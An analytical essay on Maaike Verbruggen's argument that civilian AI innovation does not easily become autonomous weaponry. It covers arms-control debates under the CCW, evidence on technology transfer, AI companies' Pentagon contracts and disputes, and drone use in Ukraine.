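# Maaike Verbruggen on civilian innovation and the arms control of autonomous weapons

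## The claim that civilian technology sets autonomous weapons apart

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A few already exist. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that stays over an area waiting for a target. When it detects the right kind of radar signal, it attacks without anyone's approval. Frank Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, divides any attack into a cycle of steps, from finding and tracking a target to selecting it and using force against it. Many weapons perform some of these steps alone. A drone, for example, may fly itself between waypoints while a person chooses what to hit. An autonomous weapon completes the whole cycle alone. Diplomats call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS.

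The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and systems that shoot down incoming missiles without human input have been in service for decades. According to Sauer, advances such as computer vision, which lets a machine interpret images, now allow armed forces to use autonomous targeting well outside those old niches. Many of these advances are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. For example, software that sorts the pictures and videos people post online differs little from the software military planners want for sifting drone footage.

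States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The 128 countries that have ratified it decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They held informal talks on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and have met in a formal expert group since 2017. In November 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they extended the discussions to 2028 without committing to binding rules.

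Maaike Verbruggen entered this debate in 2019 with a short article in the journal *Global Policy*, "The Role of Civilian Innovation in the Development of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems". She had worked at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) from 2016 to 2017, mainly on autonomous weapons and drones, according to her SIPRI staff profile, *Maaike Verbruggen*. She and her colleague Vincent Boulanin wrote the institute's report *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). She then became a doctoral researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Her thesis topic was what enables and obstructs military innovation in AI, according to *Maaike Verbruggen*, a page from the university's Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy (CSDS). The 2019 article starts from a claim about civilian technology that other people make and that is easy to mistake for her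 conclusion.

### The common claim

In its summary of the article, Utrecht University describes the common view that Silicon Valley's technology companies are far ahead of government laboratories in dual-use fields such as AI and robotics, so armed forces depend more and more on their cooperation. Those who hold this view usually add that the parts are cheap and the software is easy to copy. On this view, autonomous weapons could come from almost anywhere, whereas nuclear weapons have spread from a handful of states.

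Much of the evidence for the civilian lead comes from the institute where Verbruggen had worked. She helped to collect the data for Boulanin's (2016) *Mapping the innovation ecosystem driving the advance of autonomy in weapon systems*, which surveyed universities, government laboratories and companies and concluded that the civilian sector leads. It cites an estimate that five of the largest American defence contractors together spent about $4 billion a year on research and development, less than half of what a company like Microsoft or Toyota spent alone. Civilian companies invest more because they lose customers if they stop innovating, while an arms maker has in effect one customer, the state, and seldom develops a product without some assurance that the state will buy it. Civilian spending also makes parts cheaper. The smartphone boom reduced the cost and size of batteries, chips, cameras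 and motion sensors, and Microsoft's Kinect, a sensor for video games, gave roboticists a cheap three-dimensional scanner.

This evidence is incomplete. The United States was the only country that published a figure for its military research on autonomy ($149 million for 2015), and Boulanin found no substantial information about government projects in China, France, Israel, Italy or South Korea. He could compare civilian companies only with the military research that governments disclose. Secret programmes may be larger, though they would need a great deal of money to close the gap with civilian companies.

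Sauer also describes how the technology spreads. He prefers the word "diffusion" to "proliferation", because proliferation suggests distribution from one or a few sources, as with nuclear weapons, and he expects "an omnidirectional spread from multiple sources". If a drone or vehicle already has the necessary sensors and actuators (the motors and similar parts that let it act), making it autonomous mainly requires software, which costs almost nothing to reproduce and can be stolen by hackers. No single government has privileged access to the innovators, since the American government approaches Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and the Chinese government approaches Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Sauer therefore thinks it highly unlikely that any country could hold a monopoly like the one the United States once had in stealth aircraft.

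Sauer offers drones as an indicator of what to expect. He cites data from the New America Foundation, an American think tank, showing that thirty-eight countries possessed armed drones and twelve had carried out drone strikes. Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and Islamic State also had armed drones. This is good evidence that the flying platforms spread quickly, but weaker evidence about autonomy, since a group can fly an armed drone by remote control without the software Sauer has in mind.

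The best-known statement of the danger is the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which a group of researchers presented at an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, passed on an early count from the institute of 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. The signatories judged that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades" and predicted that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They reasoned that, unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no costly or scarce raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. They thought it would then be only a matter of time before the weapons reached the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords.

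In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described a shorter path from civilian technology to autonomous weapons. Open-source AI and light, low-power processors can turn a camera-equipped quadcopter into a home-made autonomous weapon. Commercial drones could already fly through dense obstacles and lock onto a particular person. Russell argued that once somebody adapts that software for killing, it will spread across the world, and "there is no practical way to prevent the spread of this code". He worried more about swarms than about a few such devices, which would resemble the remotely piloted drones that armed groups already fly. A small group can launch only a few remotely piloted drones at a time because they need pilots, but autonomy removes that limit. With specialised chips, the weapons might shrink to a few centimetres,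 and a million of them would fit in a shipping container.

These writers all expect autonomous weapons to spread widely, but in different ways. The signatories of the 2015 open letter feared that great powers would mass-produce the weapons and that some would leak. Sauer expects software to spread through the military hardware that states already own. In Russell's scenario, a group buys civilian drones and adapts them, which requires no army. The difference matters for Verbruggen's subject because Russell's argument would fail without the civilian product, whereas the open letter's argument hardly depends on civilian innovation. The letter's argument would hold even if arms companies had invented every component, as long as the weapons were cheap to make.

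### A reason for a ban and a reason against one

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. One is that states must act soon, before the weapons become common. The signatories of the open letter wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", and Sauer, who prefers to speak of regulation, treats rapid diffusion as one of the dangers of doing nothing. He expects this spread to hurt the strongest armies too, since cheap swarms would give weaker opponents a way to threaten them.

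The other conclusion is that a ban cannot work. Evan Ackerman, an editor at the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, replied to the open letter within days. According to Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots*, he argued that there are real barriers to making chemical and biological weapons but almost none to making killer robots, because the technology is cheap and plentiful and designing an armed robot is much like designing any other. He thought it more useful to ask whether armed robots could do better than armed humans in combat, according to io9's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*. The philosopher Patrick Lin sympathised with a ban on moral grounds but found it hard to imagine one in practice. He told io9, in remarks reproduced on the Stanford CIS website, that "it's a short hop from innocent research to weaponization."

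*Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided*, a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, also calls a ban unachievable, and points out that terrorists have killed civilians with trucks and commercial quadcopters that nobody proposes to outlaw. The analogy is poor because the open letter asked states to prohibit a kind of weapon, which they can do while leaving quadcopters on sale. Ackerman's objection is harder to answer because it concerns what people will do regardless of the law. Ian Kerr, in *A ban on killer robots is the ethical choice*, answered that the letter had shifted the question from whether a ban would be effective to whether the weapons are morally acceptable. That may be right, but it does not rebut Ackerman's prediction about behaviour.

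If a ban is meant to ensure that no autonomous weapon ever exists, Ackerman clearly has the better argument, and Russell concedes that he sees no obvious way to stop people from making such weapons at home in small numbers. Russell still supports a treaty because he wants to prevent weapons in very large numbers, which require factories and bulk purchases that governments can detect. He would have drone makers check who their customers are, limit where their drones can fly and build in a hardware switch that disables them. He also wants states to stop arms manufacturers from selling finished autonomous weapons, since controlling civilian drones is pointless if an armed group can buy finished weapons.

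Some governments worried instead that a ban would reach too far. Boulanin reported in 2016 that several CCW delegations were concerned about how a new protocol, a further set of rules under the treaty, would affect innovation, particularly civilian innovation, because so much of the underlying technology could be dual-use. He did not name the delegations or say how many there were, so it is unclear how common the worry was. It remained in 2020, when Sibylle Bauer wrote in *New technologies and armament* that arms control would have to address concerns about a "chilling effect" on peaceful research.

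This worry and Ackerman's objection could both be justified, since rules that terrorists ignored could still hamper the university laboratories that obeyed them. Boulanin advised leaving basic research alone, because civilian and military work differ little at that stage. They usually diverge later, when engineers build a product for a particular user, and he thought any monitoring should concentrate there. The signatories of the open letter feared that civilian research could suffer without a ban, because AI weapons could turn the public against the whole field and deprive society of its benefits.

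### Three claims in one

The common claim is really three claims, and a person can accept one of them while rejecting another.

1. Civilians lead the research.
2. The results transfer easily to weapons.
3. Past arms control dealt with a different kind of technology.

Boulanin's survey supports the claim that civilian innovation leads, but only in the newer software for perception and decision-making and in the cheap components that run it. To meet military demand, arms companies built the Harpy and the shipboard guns that fire at missiles.

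That lead does not mean that the technology transfers easily to military use. Sauer's point that software can be copied at almost no cost shows that a program can move from one computer to another, but not how much work it needs before it is useful in a weapon. Boulanin found that civilians lead, but added that armed forces can rarely adopt commercial autonomous technology "without substantial modifications".

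The contrast with the past is the least clear of the three, because its defenders draw it in different ways. The open letter contrasts the cheap materials needed for autonomous weapons with the scarce ones needed for nuclear weapons. Sauer argues that autonomy is harder to regulate than landmines or blinding lasers mainly because of its military value. States could accept giving up those weapons, but they expect far more from autonomy. That would be true whether civilians or the military had invented it. Some of the precedents that people cite in favour of a ban also involve civilian technology. Russell, for example, points to the rules that keep industrial chemicals out of weapons.

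Verbruggen does not deny that civilian innovation extends what is technically possible, but she disputes the second claim, that the results transfer easily to weapons. She thinks armed forces find civilian technology hard to obtain and to adapt.

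## Verbruggen's argument that civilian technology is hard to turn into weapons

Researchers knew little about how civilian innovation contributes to autonomous weapons in practice, so Verbruggen (2019), in *The Role of Civilian Innovation in the Development of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, drew on research on technology transfer. Technology transfer is the movement of knowledge, products or methods from one organisation or sector to another, in this case from civilian companies to armed forces. Molas-Gallart and McDonnell (2008), in *A Demand-Led, Network-Based Approach to Technology Transfer*, described thousands of articles, books and reports on the subject, some of which cover what helps or hinders transfer.

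This account of the five-page article is based on its abstract, Utrecht University's summary, which contains the examples, and a talk Verbruggen gave the same year. The talk was about the private sector's part in defence cooperation between Europe and North America, and Beyond the Horizon, a Brussels think tank, published the transcript. It includes much of the same material in more detail, but its examples may not appear in the article.

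In the talk, Verbruggen used the idea of a technological regime to explain the difficulty. A weapon works only as part of a larger arrangement that includes training, maintenance schedules, infrastructure, habits and relations with contractors. Software companies have a different arrangement, with its own laws and morals, so an army cannot simply move a technology from one to the other. The amount of trouble depends on whether the army wants to borrow a principle from basic research, buy a finished product off the shelf or develop something jointly with a company. She expected more obstacles the closer a technology is to a finished product, because of the late divergence that Boulanin had described.

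### Obtaining the technology

Many companies do not consider the armed forces a worthwhile customer. Selling to a government means working through its procurement bureaucracy, and according to Utrecht University's summary, governments often spend too little to justify the effort. Boulanin and Verbruggen observed in 2017 that large companies can usually earn more on the civilian market and dislike the military's demands over proprietary rights.

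The two sectors also develop products differently. Verbruggen said in her 2019 talk that in defence the government sets the requirements, development takes years, and the product then changes little over a long life. Researchers work in isolation and traditionally do not keep the intellectual property. Software engineers, by contrast, are used to sharing code and datasets online, tinkering, and deciding a good deal for themselves. A company that keeps improving its product after release will find it hard to serve a customer who fixes the specification years ahead.

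The lack of social ties matters because developers have to know what soldiers need, and soldiers have to trust them enough to explain it. Few veterans work in the American software industry, and in 2019 the armed forces had only a small, though growing, presence in Silicon Valley. Secrecy makes this worse, because civilian contractors often lack security clearances and the military cannot easily show them its data. Universities face a similar problem. Stanford, for example, lets professors hire students of any nationality for research projects, which may exclude their teams from sensitive military work, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen.

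Finally, engineers may refuse to do military work. The article's example is Project Maven, a Pentagon project that Google's managers were willing to work on but many of its employees were not. In the talk, Verbruggen gave several reasons for this resistance. Some engineers had chosen Google because of its old slogan, "don't be evil". The workforce comes from many countries, so appeals to patriotic duty are less effective. Other engineers feared that a harmless product could later become part of an autonomous weapon. They believed that weaponisation is easy, which Verbruggen doubts, and this belief helped make it harder by adding to the resistance.

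Some of this resistance may be temporary. Verbruggen noted that the protests of spring 2018 coincided with anger at President Trump's immigration policies, and that many protesters objected specifically to cooperation with the immigration enforcement agency. Engineers who object to one government's policies may work for the next. Managers can also change their policies on military work. Boston Dynamics built its legged robots under US Department of Defense contracts until Google bought the company in 2013 and indicated that it would finish those contracts but seek no new ones.

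### Making it work in war

Verbruggen, quoted by Utrecht University, says that armed forces that get hold of a civilian program cannot simply "change the names of a few variables and add a machine gun to it". They still have to adapt it to military standards and to the conditions of war.

A consumer product has to be cheap and attractive, whereas military equipment has to be robust and keep working under attack. The difference is especially large for autonomous machines. Boulanin and Verbruggen compared military robots with robots for hotels and hospitals. Designers of these civilian robots can map the building in advance, so the robot has less to recognise and fewer decisions to make, and nobody there is trying to defeat it. Boulanin and Verbruggen suggested that civilian companies lead in autonomous robotics "perhaps primarily" because they face fewer engineering difficulties. If so, their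 lead partly reflects easier tasks and is poor evidence that they could build good weapons.

Data is another obstacle. Engineers train much of this software on labelled examples, which take work to collect for any purpose. The article says war is a particularly bad source of them because it is unpredictable and follows few set patterns. In the talk, Verbruggen said that armed forces have a lot of data but have not necessarily formatted, labelled or shared it.

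Some military functions have no close civilian counterpart, so the defence sector must develop them itself. Verbruggen's examples in the talk include wargaming, teams of soldiers and machines, and swarms. Verbruggen (2021) explained in *Drone swarms* that the drones in a true swarm communicate with one another and respond to their surroundings as a group. The drones in the light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics resembled a swarm, but each flew a programmed pattern without interacting with the others, so an army that bought them would still have to develop the swarming itself.

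### An illustration: recognising pedestrians

The following comparison does not come from Verbruggen's article. Software that recognises pedestrians for a self-driving car has to detect people and predict where they will go, so that the car can avoid them. It can treat everyone alike, because the car should not hit anybody.

The law of war allows attacks on combatants but forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, so a weapon that attacks people has to tell these groups apart. Boulanin and Verbruggen quote Nathalie Weizmann, of Columbia Law School, who wrote that such a weapon would also have to recognise doubtful situations in which a human would hesitate, and then hold its fire. They reported that a maker of sentry guns for South Korea was working on software to distinguish soldiers from civilians by features such as uniforms. That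 would help, but a uniform doesn't show whether a soldier has surrendered.

The car's training data consists of people crossing roads, with no labels for who is a fighter. The images also don't match war, where people lie in ditches, hide behind walls and move through smoke. Verbruggen (2020) warned in *AI & Military Procurement* that AI performs worse when its training data differs from real-world conditions. An army also cannot ask for more predictable surroundings, whereas advocates of self-driving cars, she pointed out, wanted separate spaces without cyclists, pedestrians or ordinary cars.

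Pedestrians also have every reason to want the car to detect them, while an enemy wants the weapon to miss its targets or fire at the wrong ones. The enemy will learn what the software detects, and if it detects uniforms, fighters can take theirs off.

Someone then has to certify the system. Engineers can try to prove mathematically that its software meets its specification, or they can test it on a sample of situations. The more a system can perceive and do, the more combinations there are, until nobody can check them all. Carmakers can at least keep testing on the roads where their cars will drive, but an army can't test a weapon under the conditions of a future war. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful before using them. In practice this requirement slows few governments. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that fewer than 20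 of the treaty's 174 member states were known to have a procedure for such reviews.

The part of the car's software that finds human shapes in an image would carry over to a weapon. The gap may also narrow, because carmakers are trying to develop software that can interpret what people are doing. Someone who does not care whom the weapon kills can skip most of the work described here.

### Israel, China and the United States

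The obstacles differ between countries. Verbruggen contrasts the United States with Israel and China. In Israel, military service is compulsory and 90 per cent of technology workers are veterans, according to Utrecht University's summary. These workers already know what soldiers need, and cooperation is relatively straightforward. In China, the line between public and private is blurred. She notes that most research has concentrated on the United States, so there is less evidence about China.

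Boulanin and Verbruggen described the Chinese policy of "civil–military fusion", under which the armed forces, universities and industry jointly develop and share technology. They said it was hard to tell how far the government intended its investments in AI and robotics to produce military applications. The policy's existence does not prove that the sharing works, and Verbruggen's theory gives reasons to doubt that a government can bring it about by ordering it.

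These contrasts suggest that the obstacles to obtaining technology come largely from American circumstances, such as a professional army and an international workforce with little connection to that army. The obstacles to using the technology depend less on the country. An Israeli veteran may understand better what a weapon should do, but still needs data about war and faces an enemy who hides.

Verbruggen concludes that "effective governance is thus within reach". In Utrecht University's summary, the reason is that cooperation between the sectors is not inevitable, since companies, engineers and governments decide whether it happens.

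### Does governance follow from difficulty?

Verbruggen makes the modest claim that civilian innovation does not automatically produce major advances in autonomous weapons or cause them to spread rapidly. This is compatible with slow spread, which she expected in the talk, saying that the barriers were not fundamental and that transfer would probably increase gradually as the two sectors built better relations. Sauer could accept nearly all of this and still expect the weapons to come from many sources eventually. The theory of technology transfer gives good reasons to expect obstacles, but it does not show whether they will last two years or twenty.

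Verbruggen's argument needs another premise to show that the difficulty of turning civilian technology into weapons makes governance effective, perhaps that slow transfer gives states time to agree on rules before the weapons are common. It does give them time, but they can waste it. Verbruggen later pointed out that negotiators cannot easily predict what a technology will do until it is in wide use, when it is harder to regulate. This uncertainty gives them a reason to put off the decision. The CCW talks began in 2014, so a shortage of time can hardly be the main reason they have produced no binding rules.

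A better premise is that governments have something to regulate when civilian technology is hard to turn into weapons. If civilian software needs military data, military testing and functions that only armies want, someone has to do recognisably military work to make a weapon from it. Governments can regulate that work and leave civilian research alone, as Boulanin had already advised. This addresses their fear that regulation would harm civilian innovation. It does not help them detect violations, because a converted drone may look just like an unconverted one, even if the conversion was difficult. The study *Dual Use Deception* treats this problem separately from integration.

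The obstacles also depend on how badly a government wants the weapon. The US Air Force deployed the Predator drone even though it had failed its operational tests. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought that a major war between modern armies could remove much of the military's caution about autonomy. In peacetime or a limited war, the barriers to AI in the American armed forces are still significant, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The obstacles differ between countries too, and seem to be low in Israel, which already makes the Harpy. A treaty would have to bind the states that can easily turn civilian technology into weapons, and the obstacles Verbruggen describes give those states little reason to agree.

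Verbruggen's argument does not depend on comparing autonomous weapons with weapons that earlier treaties restricted. Neither the abstract nor Utrecht University's summary makes that comparison, so they give no basis for attributing it to Verbruggen.

Verbruggen's argument mostly does not apply to crude weapons. Anyone can buy a quadcopter in a shop without the manufacturer's cooperation or its engineers' approval, and download open-source code without a procurement office. An armed group can ignore military standards and legal reviews, and if it means to kill civilians, it does not need software that spares them. In 2017 Verbruggen had herself written, with Boulanin, that the barriers to developing autonomous systems were "very low", that nearly all the hardware was on sale, and that the main limit was the ingenuity of programmers. They called the risk from terrorists and criminals "very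 real".

The two positions are consistent, because an army needs a weapon that works reliably on a battlefield, while a terrorist may need one that works only once. More recent writers make a similar distinction. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, consider home-made mobile weapons to be within reach of any motivated group. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the simplest autonomous weapons as often fragile and, individually, no great threat to a modern army. Verbruggen's argument therefore does little to rebut Russell's scenario of a home-made weapon, but it is a much stronger objection to the idea that an army can get a dependable autonomous weapon by buying technology from Silicon Valley.

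## Evidence on how easily civilian technology becomes weaponry

Verbruggen drew the obstacles she describes from theory and a handful of mostly American cases. Since then, researchers have tried to measure how much technology moves from civilian to military use, and the largest AI companies have had to decide publicly what they will do for the Pentagon. Ukraine has also turned commercial drones into weapons while fighting a major war.

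### How much technology crosses over

Sezal and Giumelli (2022), in *Technology transfer and defence sector dynamics*, asked Dutch defence companies whether technology moves from military to civilian use or the other way. They found mostly civilian research leading to military products, above all in information technology, although they had expected the reverse. The only recent example they heard of a military invention reaching civilians was a submarine battery. They report 23 interviews in the abstract but 21 company representatives in the article itself. Eleven of these representatives gave individual interviews in 2020, and the rest took part in a workshop.

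The companies explained that civilian products reach the market sooner and are easier to integrate, and that the defence sector has less capacity for research. They also complained that security clearances are expensive and that governments decide slowly, much as Verbruggen would expect. They got round these problems by developing a product for themselves first and adapting it if the armed forces became interested.

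So technology flows to the military despite the obstacles, but the interviews can't show how much more would flow without them. Sezal and Giumelli contacted all 183 companies on the industry association's website and interviewed those that agreed, which they acknowledge may have biased the sample. A bigger problem is that all these companies already worked in the defence sector, so the sample leaves out the companies Verbruggen's theory is about, those that were put off by the paperwork.

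Caviggioli, De Marco and Scellato (2020), in *Investigating the capabilities and the competitiveness of the EU*, used patents to measure how often civilian inventions are put to military use. They examined 10 million patent families from 2002 to 2015, where a family is the set of patents protecting one invention in different countries. They used company names, classification codes and keywords to identify 85,034 families, or 0.9 per cent, as military. They counted a civilian invention as having a military use if a later military patent cited it. By this measure, 1.4 per cent of all civilian inventions had a military use, compared with 4.7 per cent of American ones. The overall share fell slightly, from 1.6 per cent in 2002 to 1.3 per cent in 2009.

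The low share is weak evidence that transfer is rare, because most inventions have no plausible military use and the share would be low even if transfer were effortless. In a sample this large, 1.4 per cent is also well over 100,000 inventions, more than all the military inventions in the sample.

Caviggioli and colleagues suggest that the decline may have occurred because arms companies built up their own expertise, the two sectors grew further apart, or conversion took longer than it used to. Computer technology was an exception, and military inventors drew on it more over time. Raytheon, an American arms manufacturer, converted the most civilian inventions, with 7.2 per cent of the cases. This fits Verbruggen's view that someone has to do specifically military work, but the method partly guarantees this result, because the researchers used arms companies' names to identify military patents.

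Patents are also a poor guide to software. The Dutch companies told Sezal and Giumelli that patenting is never a priority, because an application reveals the invention to competitors. The patent data leave out China, one of the three countries Verbruggen compared, and stop in 2015, before most of the recent growth of AI.

### Engineers who refuse

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Google responded by letting the contract expire, but Palantir, a data-analysis company, took it over and the project continued.

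Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then promised that the company would not design or deploy AI for weapons meant to hurt people. Google removed that promise from its principles in February 2025. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

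In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. About 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal, arguing that Google would neither know about harmful uses nor be able to stop them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Under the contract, the models "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts consider this wording unenforceable.

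This time management did not give way. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports several reasons why staff have lost influence. Layoffs have weakened their bargaining position, and after Maven, Google shut down many of the internal mailing lists that employees could use to organise. Rival companies had already accepted similar terms. Some employees had not heard of the deal, so the smaller number of signatures does not prove that fewer object.

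Refusal by engineers has therefore weakened considerably since 2019, at least at Google, but it has not disappeared everywhere. When OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal, at least one senior employee resigned and customers organised boycotts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised to renegotiate parts of the agreement.

### Companies that refuse

Managers can be a separate obstacle, because they decide which contracts the company signs. In February 2026, two months before accepting the classified deal, Google's managers turned down more direct weapons work. The company had been advancing in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, but it withdrew after an internal ethics review. The official reason was a lack of resources.

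Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was also working with the US military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the department used Claude widely for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. He ruled out its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He objected to the weapons mainly because he thought today's most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them, though they might eventually prove critical to national defence. According to Amodei, the department had not accepted an offer of joint research on reliability and would contract only with companies that allowed any lawful use.

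More than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told the armed forces and their contractors to stop using its products within six months. It acted under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, so the dispute went to two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she found it hard to reconcile a genuine fear of sabotage with the Pentagon's continued efforts to work with the company after designating it.

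In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The court upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk. Both rulings can stand because they concern separate government actions under different laws. Anthropic has asked the Washington court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing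 Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

If the Washington ruling survives, a company that refuses will risk more than losing one contract, which may discourage others from refusing. Nolan reports that OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have accepted similar terms, so even a determined refusal deprives the Pentagon of little. The exact terms are harder to establish, and in July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren was still asking companies about them, according to a letter from her office (2026).

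These agreements are poor evidence that civilian AI is now easy to turn into autonomous weapons. Maven's software analysed footage for people to act on, and staff officers use Claude to analyse and plan. Such systems can influence whom an army attacks, but they are not autonomous weapons. An analyst can use a general-purpose model on a military network without anyone building it into a weapon. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too slow and large to run on something like a drone. He worried more about the precedent these contracts set for later, more capable systems.

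### How governments manage private experts

The Pentagon punished a company whose products it still wanted. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) offers an explanation for this kind of difficulty. A government wants private experts to be as capable as possible and also wants to control them. Strict control makes their expertise less useful, so the government cannot fully have both.

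Johansen and Kruck found that the American government kept changing its policy on autonomous weapons between the 1990s and the early 2020s. It first developed technology together with companies. In the 2000s, as civilian AI advanced, it mostly left companies to regulate themselves. Rivalry with China then led it to build up its own research capacity in the second half of the 2010s. By the early 2020s it was relying heavily on companies again, but under stricter rules.

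Each approach left officials dissatisfied. The US Army cancelled its Future Combat Systems, a plan for networks of crewed and uncrewed vehicles that depended on unrealistic leaps in technology. The Navy repeatedly changed its requirements for a combat drone and ended up with one that refuels other aircraft. In the late 2010s, critics of the government's AI programmes blamed complicated purchasing, a shortage of data and concerns over intellectual property. These problems closely resemble the obstacles Verbruggen describes, and they persisted even though the government very much wanted the technology.

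Johansen and Kruck attribute the changes of approach to the speed of technological change and the strength of international rivalry. This explanation is less convincing. They judge that technological change slowed in the late 2010s, partly because the number of AI patents levelled off, but researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. The failed projects are good evidence of the obstacles even if this explanation is wrong.

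Low government spending has clearly become less of an obstacle. Verbruggen had said that governments often spend too little to interest software companies, but the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, according to The Next Web. Purchasing rules seem to have changed less, since in 2026 the Carnegie Endowment still described the barriers to military AI as significant.

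### Adapting drones in Ukraine

Ukraine offers the best available test of whether civilian technology needs a lot of work before it is useful in war. Its soldiers have modified commercial drones, attracting worldwide attention. Righetti and Boulanin report that its manufacturers widely use open-source flight software in drones that destroy themselves when they attack. This technology was easy to obtain, and the software's developers did not have to agree to its military use.

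Publicly available AI models needed more military work to improve drone targeting. Ukraine trained them on classified battlefield data, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote that the resulting systems can often achieve their objective with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

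Verbruggen was therefore right that civilian software needs military data. But she considered war a particularly bad source of that data, whereas Ukraine collected enough to train useful software while fighting. Armies at peace lack this source, so getting the data has become easier mainly for countries at war. There is little public evidence on how much time and money the adaptation took, which would be the most direct measure of its difficulty.

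The number of drones per target measures effectiveness, and a drone can be effective while a person still chooses what it attacks. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, Bondar describes real progress in partial autonomy, especially for aircraft. But she calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration and says that human oversight remains critical in decisions to attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after October 2025, likewise reports that uncrewed systems depend on a continuous link to a human operator and that most become useless if the enemy cuts it.

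Ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder, which warns that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous". In a comparable operation near Kharkiv in December 2024, people steered the robots by remote control.

Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at SIPRI, disagrees. In his opinion article *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, he calls these weapons a battlefield reality in Ukraine and says that they cause casualties every day. He defines them in the usual way but does not name a weapon or say how many are in use. RUSI noted in 2024 that the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition common in Ukraine, reputedly works somewhat like the Harpy, but called this uncertain. Bondar's research is more detailed than Blanchard's article, but it dates from early 2025, which is a long time ago in this war. Most uncrewed weapons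 there probably still depended on an operator in early 2026, though a few may already have been autonomous.

The technical obstacles to reliable, fully autonomous weapons are probably real. Electronic jamming gives both armies a strong reason to want drones that need no link to an operator, yet three years of full-scale war had not made fully autonomous weapons common by 2025. Commanders might instead prefer to keep people in charge, or find that remote control works well enough, but jamming makes those explanations less likely.

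### Do the obstacles apply only to sophisticated weapons?

RUSI divides autonomous weapons into three classes and assesses how likely each is to spread and how much harm it could do.

| Class | What it covers | Likelihood of spread | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable product | Home-made weapons using commercial technology | Highest | Medium |
| Military off the shelf | Ready-made weapons that manufacturers sell | High | Higher |
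| Boutique | Very expensive systems for specific threats | Low beyond the wealthiest states | Very high |

Minimum viable weapons are crude, and the obstacles Verbruggen describes mostly do not apply to them. They look easier to build under RUSI's definition of an autonomous weapon than they would under a stricter one, because RUSI's does not require the weapon to distinguish between kinds of target.

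The manufacturer of a military off-the-shelf weapon faces much greater obstacles than the customer, because it has to adapt the technology and make it work in combat. Once it has done so, a buyer mainly needs money. RUSI judges that military advances in autonomy depend more on will and ethics than on technical hurdles, and that these products are spreading quickly. Verbruggen's argument is therefore more useful for judging who can develop such weapons than who will have them.

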